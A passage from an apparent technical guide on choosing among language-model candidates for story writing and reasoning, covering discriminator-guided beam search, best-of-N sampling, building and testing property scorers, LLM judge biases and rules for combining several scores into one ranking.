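- The word-choice scorer learned how the vocabulary of human writers differed from the generator's.

The system used beam search, which develops several partial texts at once. At each step, the generator proposed the ten most likely next words for each of ten partial texts, which made 100 candidates. The system scored all 100 with the combined formula given earlier, then randomly drew ten to keep, favouring higher scores. A temperature of 1.8 made the odds more even, so that the system also kept some lower-scoring but different texts.

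In a simpler design that the team had found inadequate, the generator ran the beam search alone and the discriminators rescored only the final list. The texts on that list were too alike for the discriminators to make much difference, because a beam search keeps the most probable texts, which often share most of their words. The problem is less severe for independent samples, which is why Cobbe and colleagues could later gain so much by rescoring finished solutions.

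Crowd workers judged 100 passages from each source. On hotel reviews, they preferred the full system to the base generator by 47% to 34%, similar to the lead on novels reported earlier. They also preferred the system's text to the real continuation on novels, by 53% to 29%, but on hotel reviews they preferred the human text, by 57% to 25%. The team noted that the real continuations of novels were more surprising and referred to earlier parts of the book, and that it was hard to get crowd workers to spend much time on each example. The workers' preference for the system's text on novels was therefore probably due more to hurried reading than to its quality.

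The team also tested each discriminator alone on hotel reviews.

| Discriminators in use | Better than base generator | Worse than base generator |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 47% | 34% |
| Repetition only | 50% | 27% |
| Contradiction only | 39% | 41% |
| Word choice only | 38% | 38% |
| Relevance only | 36% | 42% |

Only the repetition scorer improved overall quality by itself. It did better alone than in the ensemble, although the team never compared the two directly. Repetition was the generator's worst fault, so fixing it seems to have made everything else read better. On a scale from −2 to 2, the repetition scorer improved contradiction ratings by 0.30, compared with 0.02 for the contradiction scorer.

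The team considered the contradiction scorer the weakest of the four and suggested two reasons. It had been trained on sentence pairs unlike novels or reviews, and it could update its score only at the end of a sentence. Because the search chose among candidates after every word, it might already have discarded the alternatives by the time the scorer detected a contradiction.

The relevance scorer in the plot system described earlier had a related problem because it had to judge unfinished plots. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that a verifier which works on completed outputs may give no useful information about partial ones.

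Left-to-right search can also lead to dead ends. *To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021) describes cases in which a discriminator classified every remaining candidate as machine-like, and the search could not revise its earlier choices. The paper's remedy is a tree search that explores possible continuations before choosing the next token, which takes much more computation.

### Scoring passage by passage

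A passage is long enough to contain events and short enough that discarding it wastes little computation. *Re3* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that worked in passages to write stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words. This system, too, is dated, because it used GPT-3 with prompts of no more than about 1,000 tokens, and current models can read and write far more at once.

The system first asked GPT-3 for a setting, characters and a three-point outline. It then wrote four passages of 256 tokens for each point, 12 in total. For each passage, it gave GPT-3 the relevant parts of the plan, a summary of recent events and the previous passage. GPT-3 typically returned ten candidates per call.

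Simple rules removed obvious failures, including empty passages, repeated sequences of five or more words, phrases such as "copyright" that belong on a web page, and narration in the first or second person. Two trained models then ranked the remaining passages. The coherence reranker was trained to distinguish the true continuation of a human story from a random passage from the same story or another one. The relevance reranker, trained on 2,000 examples that paired passages with correct or incorrect summaries, assessed whether a passage matched the current point of the outline.

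Yang and colleagues tested this stage by removing it. Crowd workers judged 42.3% of the stories coherent without it and 56.0% with it. The share judged relevant to the premise rose from 42.7% to 63.3%. The stories produced with reranking were also more interesting and had fewer writing problems. Removing the planning stage lowered coherence by 17 points and relevance by 13, so choosing among drafts mattered about as much as having a plan. However, the reranking stage also included the filters, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from simple filtering rules.

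Contradictions were again the hardest fault to catch. A separate part of the system kept a list of facts about each character, such as age, occupation and family, and checked each new passage against it. In the lighthouse story, an entry recording the brother's death should expose the contradiction in continuation D. The team tested this detector on 200 pairs of character descriptions and stories, half of them contradictory. Its ROC-AUC was 0.684, meaning it scored a contradictory pair higher than a consistent one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The system used the detector to edit the chosen passage, not to rank candidates, and removing the editing stage made no clear difference to the judges' ratings.

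Choosing the best next passage does not guarantee a good story. In one of the team's examples, a man who is the heroine's lover in the outline first appears in the story as her friend's fiancé. Once the system accepted that passage, later passages had to work around it. The outline eventually brought the plot back on course, but the contradiction stayed in the text.

### Scoring whole outputs

Scoring finished outputs is the simplest arrangement. The generator needs no modification, the candidates can be generated in parallel, and the scorer can evaluate the beginning and ending together. However, a fault in the second paragraph spoils everything after it, and the system generates the rest of the story before the scorer can detect the fault.

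Suppose a story has 12 passages, and each has an 80% chance of being free of serious faults, whatever came before. A whole story is then clean only 6.9% of the time, and a set of ten stories includes at least one clean story 51% of the time. Generating ten candidates for each passage takes the same amount of writing, but a clean passage is almost always available, so choosing with a perfect scorer would nearly always produce a clean story. However, the scorer has to choose 12 times, and if it picks a clean passage 95% of the time, the finished story is clean only 54% of the time. Scoring by passage is therefore worthwhile only if the scorer is very reliable on passages. It also cannot catch a fault that no single passage reveals, such as a mystery that the story never resolves.

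In recent fiction studies described earlier, Motwani and colleagues had models choose among whole stories, while Deering and Penn scored sequences of passages. The studies differ in too many other ways to show which unit is better for current models.

### Letting the number of candidates vary

A fixed N wastes samples on easy prompts and may be too small for hard ones. Where answers can match exactly, as in mathematics, agreement can indicate when to stop. After each new answer, the method of Komiyama and colleagues estimates how likely the leading answer is to be the model's most common one, and it stops when the evidence passes a set threshold. Three identical answers in a row may be enough, while a split vote leads to more samples. On MATH-500, an average of three samples matched the accuracy of a fixed ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed 100. The saving in tokens was smaller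 than the saving in samples, because the method stops early mainly on easy problems, which often have short solutions.

This rule selects the model's most frequent answer, whether or not it is correct, and it cannot work for stories, since no two are identical. A scorer can provide the stopping signal instead. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), a verifier scores two candidates, and more are generated only if it rates both as wrong. With a 32-billion-parameter generator on a 2025 mathematics contest, this method reached 77% accuracy with three-quarters of the tokens that majority voting used. A verifier can also pick a correct candidate when the majority answer is wrong. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares the two methods on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with 32 candidates per prompt. On prompts with both correct and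 incorrect candidates, majority voting chose wrongly 24.7% of the time and the verifier 3.1%.

For stories, the equivalent rule would be to keep drawing candidates until one passes a threshold on every property. With a threshold of 0.7, continuation A in the lighthouse table would pass and the other three would fail. The rule also needs a limit on the number of draws, because on some prompts no candidate will ever pass.

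The success of such a rule depends on how often the scorer accepts bad candidates. Suppose p is again 0.05 and the scorer accepts 90% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts 45 of the 50 good ones and 95 of the 950 bad ones, so only 32% of the accepted candidates are good. Iyengar proves that if a system chooses at random among accepted candidates, its success rate is the share of accepted candidates that are good times the chance that the scorer accepts at least one. Going from 16 candidates to 64 therefore raises success only from 29% to 32%, while coverage rises from 56% to 96%. Stopping at the first accepted candidate also gives 32% success, with about seven draws on average.

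Real systems show the same plateau. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), doubling the candidates from 8 to 16 raised coverage on hard problems from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the accuracy of the selected answers barely changed, from 37.9% to 38.0%. With some scorers, adding more candidates makes the result worse.

### Choosing the unit and N

These results suggest a procedure.

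1. **Find the shortest piece of text that can show the fault.** A few words can reveal repetition. A contradiction needs at least a complete sentence and the earlier text it conflicts with. An unresolved mystery needs the whole story. Where properties need different lengths, a system can filter passages for repetition and narration, then rank finished stories for plot.

2. **Test the scorer on pieces of that length.** Take finished outputs that people have already judged, cut them off at the proposed point and score the openings. If those scores do not predict the judgements, use a longer unit.

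3. **Run a pilot.** Generate perhaps 32 candidates for each of a few dozen typical prompts, and have people mark which are good. If c of the n candidates for a prompt are good, the coverage of k candidates is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 3 good candidates out of 32, for example, a batch of 8 has 59% coverage. Work this out for each prompt before averaging, since averaging p first gives an estimate that is too high.

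4. **Compare coverage with the success of the selected candidate.** Draw batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16 from the pilot, let the scorer choose from each, and record how often its choice is good. If coverage is low and barely rising, vary the prompts or add a generator. If coverage is rising but selected success is not, stop increasing N and work on the scorer.

5. **Choose the smallest N at which selected success levels off, and check it on new prompts.** If prompts vary widely in difficulty, use a stopping threshold with that N as the upper limit.

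Iyengar tested a more formal version of this approach, which fits a statistical model to a labelled pilot and uses it to divide a budget between generators, samples and verification. On new problems in mathematics, science and code, its plans came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. Those tasks had answer keys or tests, whereas a pilot for stories depends on human judgements, which cost more and are less consistent. Small differences between neighbouring values of N will therefore often be too uncertain to act on.

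## Building a scorer for one property

Drawing more candidates helps only while the scorer can tell which ones are good. Building a scorer takes five steps: state the property, decide what counts as a violation, collect examples, train a model or write a prompt, and test the result on the generator's own outputs. An invented example based on the lighthouse story illustrates these steps.

### Stating the property

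Suppose a designer wants characters to know only what they have had a chance to learn. In the lighthouse story, the letter reveals that the keeper's brother owed money. If the keeper reads it alone and the ferryman then offers to help with the debt, readers will wonder how he found out. A usable rule is that a character may mention or act on a fact only after seeing it, hearing it or having enough evidence to infer it.

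Borderline cases show whether the rule is clear enough to apply.

| Event in the story | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The keeper reads the letter alone, and a minute later the ferryman mentions the debt. | Violation |
| She reads it aloud to him, and he mentions the debt. | Acceptable |
| He sees her counting coins and asks whether she owes money. | Acceptable, because he could infer it |
| The narrator mentions the debt before anybody opens the letter. | Acceptable, because the narrator is not a character |
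| A week passes, and the ferryman mentions the debt. | Undecided |

In the last case, the keeper could have told him during the week. A scorer that accepts everything a character could have learned outside the narrated scenes will miss many faults, but one that accepts none of it will penalise stories for skipping routine conversations. The designer might accept such knowledge unless the story rules it out, for example by saying the keeper kept the letter secret. It helps to have two people label the same fifty or so stories at this stage, since their disagreements show where the rule is still vague.

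### How faulty examples shape a trained scorer

A trained scorer learns whatever separates the good examples from the bad ones, as the shuffled-event scorers showed. Deleting the scene in which a character learns a fact is an easy way to make faulty examples for the knowledge rule, but it makes every faulty story shorter than its original and leaves many with abrupt jumps. The scorer could then do well by measuring length or detecting gaps.

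A safer method is to swap names in a pair of sentences such as "The keeper reads the letter in silence while the ferryman ties up the boat. That night the keeper tells the ferryman that they must pay the debt." Swapping the names in only one sentence creates a violation, because the person who mentions the debt has not read the letter. Swapping them in both gives another consistent story. All four versions contain the same words the same number of times, so a model that only counts words can do no better than guess. The scorer must check whether the person who spoke is the one who read the letter. It also needs many different stories, or it will learn only this one pattern.

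Training a simple word-count model first, much as the plot-scoring team did, can expose shortcuts in any set of examples, except those that depend on word order. The words the model relies on often show what the shortcut is.

Faulty examples can also be so obvious that the scorer learns little from them. In *Learning to Write with Coherence from Negative Examples*, Son, Lim and colleagues (2022) trained a generator, but they needed wrong story endings for a similar purpose. When they took endings at random from other stories, three people made only 3 mistakes in 90 attempts to identify the right one. Endings that people had written to be wrong were harder to tell from the right one. In one story, Karen and her new roommate enjoy a concert together, and the wrong ending says that Karen hated her roommate. A scorer can't reject that ending on topic alone, because it mentions the right person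 and subject.

A different problem arises when the good and bad examples come from different writers. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, first paired human stories with model-written ones. Their reward model quickly learned to tell these apart but performed poorly, which they attributed to the large quality gap and surface differences. They then made pairs in which the two stories were more alike. For about 30,000 pairs, a language model rewrote a human story under tight limits, such as changing only the ending. For about 10,000 more, two models continued the same opening, but only one was given the human author's continuation, and the team labelled that model's version as better.

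The team checked the assumptions behind these methods on only 20 samples each. In the rewritten pairs, the better story is also always the human original, so a scorer could still learn to recognise traces of a model's rewriting. Having the model make a harmless change to the good story too would reduce that risk.

Training pairs also need to be balanced for length. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) paired Reddit stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more upvotes as better. They used a pair only if the more popular story was also the newer one, because older stories have had longer to collect votes. The preferred story was longer in 65% of the pairs, so they removed pairs until this was true about half the time. A small model trained on the remaining 43,827 pairs did better than the same model trained on 1.03 million pairs without length balancing. The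 model trained on the larger set levelled off at 70% accuracy and usually favoured the longer story.

Artificial faults should be only part of the training set, because a generator's real mistakes may look different. If 5% of its ordinary stories break the knowledge rule, 200 stories will contain only about ten violations. Prompts about secrets, letters and eavesdropping should produce more of them. Readers can mark each violation and repair it with the smallest possible change, which gives a closely matched pair. The set also needs originally sound stories from the same prompts. Without them, the scorer may learn to treat secrets themselves as a fault.

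### Writing a prompt instead

A prompted scorer needs no training set, but it still needs labelled examples for testing. Its prompt can divide the judgement into steps. *VERDI* (2026) describes a method for checking text against a source document. In a single call, a language model extracts the text's claims, checks each against the source and combines the results. If the text makes no claims, the check ends with the verdict "nothing to verify".

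A prompt for the knowledge rule could follow the same pattern:

1. List every point at which a character speaks or acts on a fact.
2. For each one, quote the earlier passage that let the character learn it.
3. Report every fact that has no such passage.

*VERDI* also uses a simple program to look for the judge's quotations in the source, allowing for small differences in wording. The same check would show when a judge had invented a passage. Nobody appears to have tested this adaptation on stories.

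The designer must also decide how to turn the list into a score. The simplest score is the share of facts with a source, but a story with one violation among twenty facts would score 0.95, even if that violation ruins the plot. Counting violations, or failing any story that has one, may better match how readers react.

### Many yes-or-no checks: Multi-Agent Verification

A single prompt can overlook a fault that another prompt would catch. Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, therefore judged each candidate with a panel of "aspect verifiers", each of which is a language model with a prompt that asks for one yes-or-no verdict. They varied three things:

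- the model, either Gemini-1.5-Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the aspect, such as logical soundness, factual correctness or unit conversions
- the strategy, such as answering directly, working step by step, trying edge cases or explaining the solution differently

Ten combinations of aspect and strategy, each on both models, gave 20 verifiers. The generator wrote 16 candidates for each question, and the candidate with the most approvals won. Every vote counted equally:

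score of a candidate = verifiers that approve it / verifiers asked

The team chose yes-or-no verdicts because they are easy to combine. Reward models trained on different data use different scales, so their scores can't simply be added.

For each test, the team used separate validation questions to find the subset of verifiers with the best average result across eight generators. The name of an aspect was a poor guide to its usefulness. The subset for mathematics included a verifier for unit conversions but neither of the two for mathematical correctness. Selection brought only a small gain, between 0 and 4 points over using all 20 verifiers on the two tests where the team compared them.

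The next table shows how many of the eight generators did better or worse with this method than with each of two alternatives, a reward model and the majority answer. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, GPQA Diamond covers graduate-level science, and HumanEval consists of short programming problems.

| Test | Verifiers | Questions | Compared with reward model | Compared with majority answer |
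|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6 | 300 | 7 better, 1 worse | 6 better, 2 worse |
| MMLU-Pro | 8 | 300 | 8 better | 7 better, 1 worse |
| GPQA Diamond | 7 | 100 | 3 better, 2 equal, 3 worse | 6 better, 1 equal, 1 worse |
| HumanEval | 14 | 100 | 3 better, 3 equal, 2 worse | 6 better, 2 worse |

With Gemini-1.5-Flash as the generator on MATH, the verifiers reached 66.0% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for the reward model, 59.0% for the majority answer and 52.7% for a single attempt. The lead over the reward model is only 13 of the 300 questions, so no single comparison is strong evidence, but most of them favour the verifiers.

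Some of the losses were large. On HumanEval with Gemma-2-9B as the generator, the verifiers reached 32% and the reward model 51%. On MATH with GPT-4o, the verifiers reached 76.3% and the reward model 80.7%. GPT-4o scored 92% on HumanEval with the verifiers, below the 94% it scored with a single attempt. The verifiers ran on smaller models than GPT-4o, which may have limited how much they could improve its results.

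Panels of varied verifiers did better than their single best verifier, run the same number of times, in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was GPQA Diamond with Gemini-1.5-Pro, where repeating the best verifier scored 55% and the varied panel scored 49%.

A yes-or-no vote can be misleading when a verifier has nothing to check. In one printed example, a verifier for unit conversions approved a wrong solution because the problem contained no units, and its vote counted as much as any other. A third option, like the "nothing to verify" verdict in *VERDI*, would avoid this.

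The other example involves numbers between 100 and 200 that cannot be turned into a time on a 12-hour clock by inserting a colon. One such number is 164, but 131 doesn't count because it can become 1:31. The candidate solution overlooked one-digit hours and reached a wrong answer. Four of five verifiers rejected it, but the three that gave reasons made mistakes of their own, listing numbers such as 131 or 117 as impossible times. These mistakes don't show up in a vote count, so a designer should read a sample of the explanations.

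For a story, the verifiers on the panel could all check the same aspect, such as what each character knows, using different strategies. One could trace where each character learned each fact, another could retell the story from one character's point of view, and another could list what each character knows at the end of each scene.

### Finer scores and narrower questions

Six votes can produce only seven different totals, so some of 16 candidates must tie. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid ties by averaging all the scores a judge could give, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. An ordinary judge reports only one score, usually the most probable.

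Suppose a judge rates two stories from 1 to 5. It gives the first story a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and the second a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 3. An ordinary judge would give both stories a 4, the most likely rating, but their probability-weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.9.

The full method also averages over C criteria and K repeated evaluations:

R(x, y) = (1/CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, y) · φ(v_g)

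Here x is the task, y is the candidate, c is a criterion, k is a repetition, v_g is a possible score token, and φ turns that token into a number.

The team tested the method on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. Its ordinary scores tied in 26.7% of comparisons, while averaged scores never tied and were higher for the successful attempt 74.7% of the time. Repeating the evaluation 16 times raised this to 77.5%, but further repeats would add little where the model makes the same mistake every time.

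A case study shows the cost of breaking ties. The team had the judge compare one correct and one faulty attempt 100 times.

| Scoring method | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Faulty attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Averaged score, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Averaged score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The ordinary judge never ranked the faulty attempt higher, but it usually tied the two. Breaking its 88 ties at random would pick the correct attempt about 56 times in 100, so the averaged scores still contain useful extra information.

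Narrower questions helped by a similar amount. The team asked whether an attempt met every requirement, whether its output had the right format, and whether its logs were free of errors, rather than whether it was correct overall. Each criterion alone gave 75.2% to 76.4% accuracy, and the three together gave 78.3%. Part of this gain may come from the extra evaluations, since repeating the same question helps too. In fiction, "Is this character consistent?" could become separate questions about facts, knowledge, speech and motives.

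Many leading models do not reveal their token probabilities, so Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of each pair of attempts, then gave the analysis to Gemini 2.5 Flash and read that model's score probabilities. With one evaluation, this method ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores.

### Scorers for writing quality

Other scorers judge a story as a whole, so their scores combine many properties. They can still serve as one member of an ensemble or as a check on it. Researchers have compared them with human preferences in several ways. Fein and colleagues ask the scorer which of two Reddit stories received more upvotes. Xia and colleagues ask it to pick the best of four stories on the same premise. Language models chose most of the correct answers by vote, and people then verified them. *Beyond Correctness*, a 2025 paper from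 ByteDance Seed and M-A-P, uses 1,800 pairs of model-written texts in English and Chinese. The team screened out factual and grammatical errors and large differences in length, so that the texts would differ mainly in creativity, style and emotional effect.

| Test | Best prompted judge | Best trained scorer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues, Reddit pairs | 73% | 78% | 50% |
| Xia and colleagues, best of four | 66.3% | 75.0% | 25% |
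| *Beyond Correctness*, English pairs | 68.7% | 81.8% | 50% |

The best trained scorer beat the best prompted judge each time, but other trained scorers did much worse. A second model that Xia and colleagues trained on the same data reached only 61.4%, below GPT-4o. In *Beyond Correctness*, reward models that output only a number averaged 52.7% and prompted judges averaged 53.9%, both close to guessing. The prompted judges in all three tests date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

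The evidence conflicts on whether a scorer should write out its reasoning first. *Beyond Correctness* credits reasoning for its 81.8% result, but two other models of the same type reached only 56.8% and 62.5% on the English pairs, so reasoning cannot be the whole explanation. Fein and colleagues found that training a scorer to reason first lowered its agreement with readers to 72%. A designer should test the scorer with and without reasoning. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% agreement for a scorer that critiques two texts and then chooses between them, and argues that comparisons are more stable than separate scores.

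Results on human-written stories may not carry over to a generator's candidates. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then showed people the stories that their trained scorer had ranked best and worst. People preferred the top story 57% of the time and the bottom one 41%. This is much weaker than the scorer's 78% on Reddit pairs, even though the test compared the two extremes of each ranking. The best prompted judge did no better than chance.

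A scorer can also do well on one definition of good writing and fail on another. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) describes a reward model trained on professional writers' edits, and expert readers' judgements agreed with its scores. But on the four-story test by Xia and colleagues, the same model picked the preferred story 24.0% of the time, about as often as guessing would. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) notes that human raters of creative writing often disagree with each other, which limits how well any scorer can match them. The designer should therefore collect preferences from the readers who will use the system.

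### Length, position and familiar style

Model judges often favour longer texts. One way to detect this is to collect pairs of stories in which readers preferred the longer one half the time, and count how often the scorer picks the longer one. A rate well above half indicates a bias. Another test is to add sentences that contribute nothing to a story and see whether its score rises.

A judge that compares two stories may also favour whichever comes first or second. Running every comparison in both orders shows how often the order changes the verdict. If the judge picks whichever story comes first in both runs for 20 of 100 pairs, those 20 verdicts don't measure quality, and the designer can treat them as ties. Fein and colleagues averaged each prompted judge's accuracy over both orders. To reduce computation for large batches, Kwok and colleagues arrange the candidates in a random circle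 and compare neighbours, so that each candidate appears once in each position. A scorer that reads one story at a time avoids this problem.

Preference for a familiar style is harder to measure. Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models did much worse when a human had written the preferred story and models the other three than when models had written all four. They concluded that the reward models tended to favour model-written text. Their own scorer did better on the human stories, but the human story was the right answer in every such case, and about 30,000 of the scorer's training pairs also had human text labelled as better. A scorer that simply favoured human writing could get the same result. A fair test also needs cases in which readers preferred the model's story.

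Researchers can test whether a judge favours its own model family by having several judges rate stories from several generators and comparing each judge's ranking with that of human readers. This bias matters most when the candidates come from different generators. If one model writes all the candidates, a general preference for its style raises every score, though the judge may still favour the most typical candidate over a more original one.

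### Testing on the generator's own outputs

The final test should use new candidates from the generator whose outputs the scorer will score. When violations are rare, a scorer that passes every story looks accurate, so it is better to report separately how many violations the scorer catches and how many sound stories it rejects.

The comparisons should also be between candidates for the same prompt, since a reranker chooses among those. If a test mixes prompts, a scorer can look good by giving higher scores to answers to easy prompts. *Token-Level Verification under Controlled Evaluation* examined methods for detecting wrong mathematical answers from a model's uncertainty about its own tokens. These methods had reached a ROC-AUC of 0.80 or more in looser tests, but only 0.60 to 0.75 when the evaluation compared answers to the same problem.

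Small tests leave a wide margin of error. If the scorer ranks 32 of 40 pairs correctly, its measured accuracy is 80%, with a margin of about 12 points either way. With 160 pairs, the margin falls to about 6 points.

The designer should also read the winning candidates for a few dozen prompts, because a scorer that ranks most pairs correctly can still reward an unwanted way of satisfying the rule. For example, a story in which nobody learns a secret cannot break the knowledge rule, so this scorer may favour stories where the letter stays unopened.

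## Combining the scores and picking a winner

Once each property has a tested scorer, every candidate has several scores, but the reranker must return a single candidate. It needs a way to make the scores comparable and a rule for combining them, and either choice can change which candidate wins.

### Putting scores on a common scale

Suppose a relevance scorer gives values from 0 to 1, while a reward model for character gives values from −8 to 8. If a program adds them, the reward model's score will determine the winner in almost every case. *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) describes how the score with the largest variance dominates the sum, and corrects this by dividing each score by a measure of its spread. Subtracting each scorer's mean as well would not change the winner, because it would shift every candidate's total by the same amount.

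A constant offset in one model's scores can change which candidate wins when the rule multiplies scores, takes the lowest one or compares them with a threshold. Offsets cause particular trouble with reward models trained on pairs of answers, because training uses only the difference between the two answers' rewards. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that the offset can therefore vary from prompt to prompt, so a reward of 2 could mark an excellent answer to one prompt and a poor answer to another.

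Scores on the same scale can still differ in meaning. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that some of their scorers gave a set of answers mostly very high or very low scores, while scores from others for the same set had a nearly flat distribution, so a 0.8 from one scorer was not equivalent to a 0.8 from another.

The usual remedy is to convert each score to a z-score:

z = (s − mean) / standard deviation

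*DARC* (2026) calculates the mean and standard deviation separately for each scorer and prompt, so it must score all the candidates before comparing any. Z-scores can also magnify trivial differences. If four stories have relevance scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.91 and 0.92, the lowest and highest become −1.2 and 1.2. Character scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 give the same z-scores, although only the character scores differ seriously. Measuring the spread over many earlier prompts, as the audio-video method does, reduces this problem.

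Ranking the candidates on each property is simpler. The best candidate gets 1, the next gets 2, and so on, so neither the scale of the scores nor extreme values matter. However, ranks discard the size of each difference, so a candidate that narrowly comes second gets the same rank as one that comes a distant second.

Calibration converts each score to an estimate of a shared quantity, such as the probability that a reader would accept the story on that property. It keeps the margins between candidates and gives each number a meaning, but it needs labelled examples for every scorer and may fail on a new generator or kind of prompt. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) builds a common reference point into the reward model itself. Its annotators can reject all the candidates for a prompt, and a reward of zero means an answer is only as good as rejecting them all.

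Calibration does not always help. *VoirDire* (2026) applied six combination rules to language-model judges' scores before and after calibration. Calibration reduced the error of all six rules on the Review-5K dataset, but on a Yelp dataset it helped two and harmed four, including plain averaging and majority voting.

### Six rules and one example

Suppose the generator writes three new continuations of the lighthouse story. Each score, invented for this example, is a calibrated probability that a reader would accept the story on the property being scored.

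| Continuation | Relevance | Event order | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

In the rules below, sⱼ is a candidate's score on property j, wⱼ is a weight and t is a threshold.

- **Weighted sum:** S = Σ wⱼ sⱼ. With equal weights, this ranks candidates by their mean score.
- **Sum of log-probabilities:** S = Σ wⱼ log sⱼ. With equal weights, this ranks candidates by the product of their scores. Researchers call it a product of experts.
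- **Minimum:** S = min sⱼ, so a candidate is only as good as its worst property.
- **Votes:** S = the number of properties on which sⱼ ≥ t.
- **Filter, then score:** discard every candidate that falls below a threshold on a required property, then rank the rest by another rule.
- **Learned classifier:** P(good) = σ(b + Σ wⱼ sⱼ), where σ is the function that turned reward differences into probabilities earlier, and b and the weights come from labelled candidates.

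The next table uses made-up classifier weights of 1 for relevance, 2 for order and 4 for character. Weights like these might result if readers cared most about character. The table's entries are the weighted sums before σ is applied, and they leave out b because it is the same for every candidate.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.717 | 0.700 | 0.713 | A |
| Product | 0.257 | 0.343 | 0.327 | B |
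| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.55 | B |
| Votes at 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | B and C tie |
| At least 0.5 on everything, then mean | Discarded | 0.700 | 0.713 | C |
| Learned classifier | 3.95 | 4.90 | 4.49 | B |

Each continuation can win under a reasonable rule. The mean favours A by only 0.003, and a small change in the weights changes the winner. If character has weight w and the other two properties share the rest equally, A wins when w is below 34%, C wins between 34% and 41%, and B wins above 41%. Votes also depend heavily on the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.65 makes B the outright winner, but at 0.75 A wins and B gets no votes.

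Ranking the candidates on each property doesn't produce a winner, because every candidate comes first on one property, second on another and third on the remaining one. Comparing them in pairs doesn't produce one either, because A beats B on two of the three properties, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

Min-max scaling can also defeat the purpose of a rule that penalises low scores, because it sets the lowest score in a batch to 0 and the highest to 1. In the lighthouse example, it would give A zero for character, B zero for relevance and C zero for order, so all three products would be zero. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which ranks sets of recommended items, uses min-max scaling with a weighted geometric mean (a form of product) and replaces very low values with 0.0001. With that change, A would have the highest product. B's relevance score of 0.70 is acceptable, but scaling reduces it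 to 0 because it is the lowest of the three. This effect is strongest in small batches, but it shows why a rule that penalises low scores needs scores with an absolute meaning.

### When strengths may offset weaknesses

A weighted sum suits properties that can compensate for each other. For example, many readers will forgive a slow opening if the dialogue is lively. It does not suit requirements that must all hold. If a character's dead brother walks in from the kitchen, high relevance does not make up for the contradiction.

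A filter is the most direct rule for requirements with a clear pass mark. If it rejects every candidate, the system needs a fallback, such as generating more. Wrong rejections also accumulate, because a good story has to pass every filter. If ten independent filters each pass 95% of good stories, only about 60% of good stories pass all ten.

Ranking candidates by their lowest score needs no pass mark, but it ignores all the other scores. Two stories with a lowest score of 0.6 tie even if one is excellent in every other respect. One mistaken low score is also enough to reject a good candidate, and this risk grows with the number of scorers.

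The product is a compromise that depends on every score in proportion, so doubling one score from 0.1 to 0.2 helps as much as doubling another from 0.4 to 0.8. If the scores are probabilities and the judgements are independent, the product is the probability that the story is acceptable on every property. B's product of 0.343 would then mean that about a third of such stories meet all three requirements.

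There is little direct evidence on which rule works best for story properties. *Grounding the Score* (2026) reranked eight solutions to problems involving images and found that a geometric mean was the best or nearly the best of five rules. However, the mean combined one scorer's marks for successive steps of a solution, not different scorers' marks for different properties. *SAIL-RL* (2025) compared a product of rewards with their average when training models that reason about images. Training with the product led to scores 2.3 to 3.3 points higher on three benchmarks. Both results concern reasoning, where one bad step can spoil an answer, so they favour strict rules more than a test on stories might.

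The classifier above learns its weights from labelled examples, but it still adds the weighted scores together, so a high score can offset a low one. Decision trees can instead learn conditional rules, such as counting relevance only if the character score is above 0.5. They also don't need normalised scores, because they only compare each score with a cut-off.

Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, trained such a model to choose among answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Its five inputs were the answer's length, its frequency relative to the most common answer, its closeness in meaning to the average answer, and two measures of how coherent and consistent its reasoning was. They trained it by comparing answers to the same question, giving more weight to mistakes that did more damage to the ranking. The inputs interacted in ways that a weighted sum would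 miss. On PopQA, a test of facts about often obscure subjects, the model did better with 18 samples than majority voting with 99, but on the MATH500 problems it was only competitive with the alternatives.

### Making a sum behave like "and"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues proposed a transform that lets a designer add reward-model scores without allowing one property to make up for another. They call an output "good" on a property if people would prefer it to a reference output for the same prompt. If rⱼ is the output's reward on property j and rⱼ(ref) is the reference's reward, the combined score is

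u = Σ log σ(rⱼ − rⱼ(ref))

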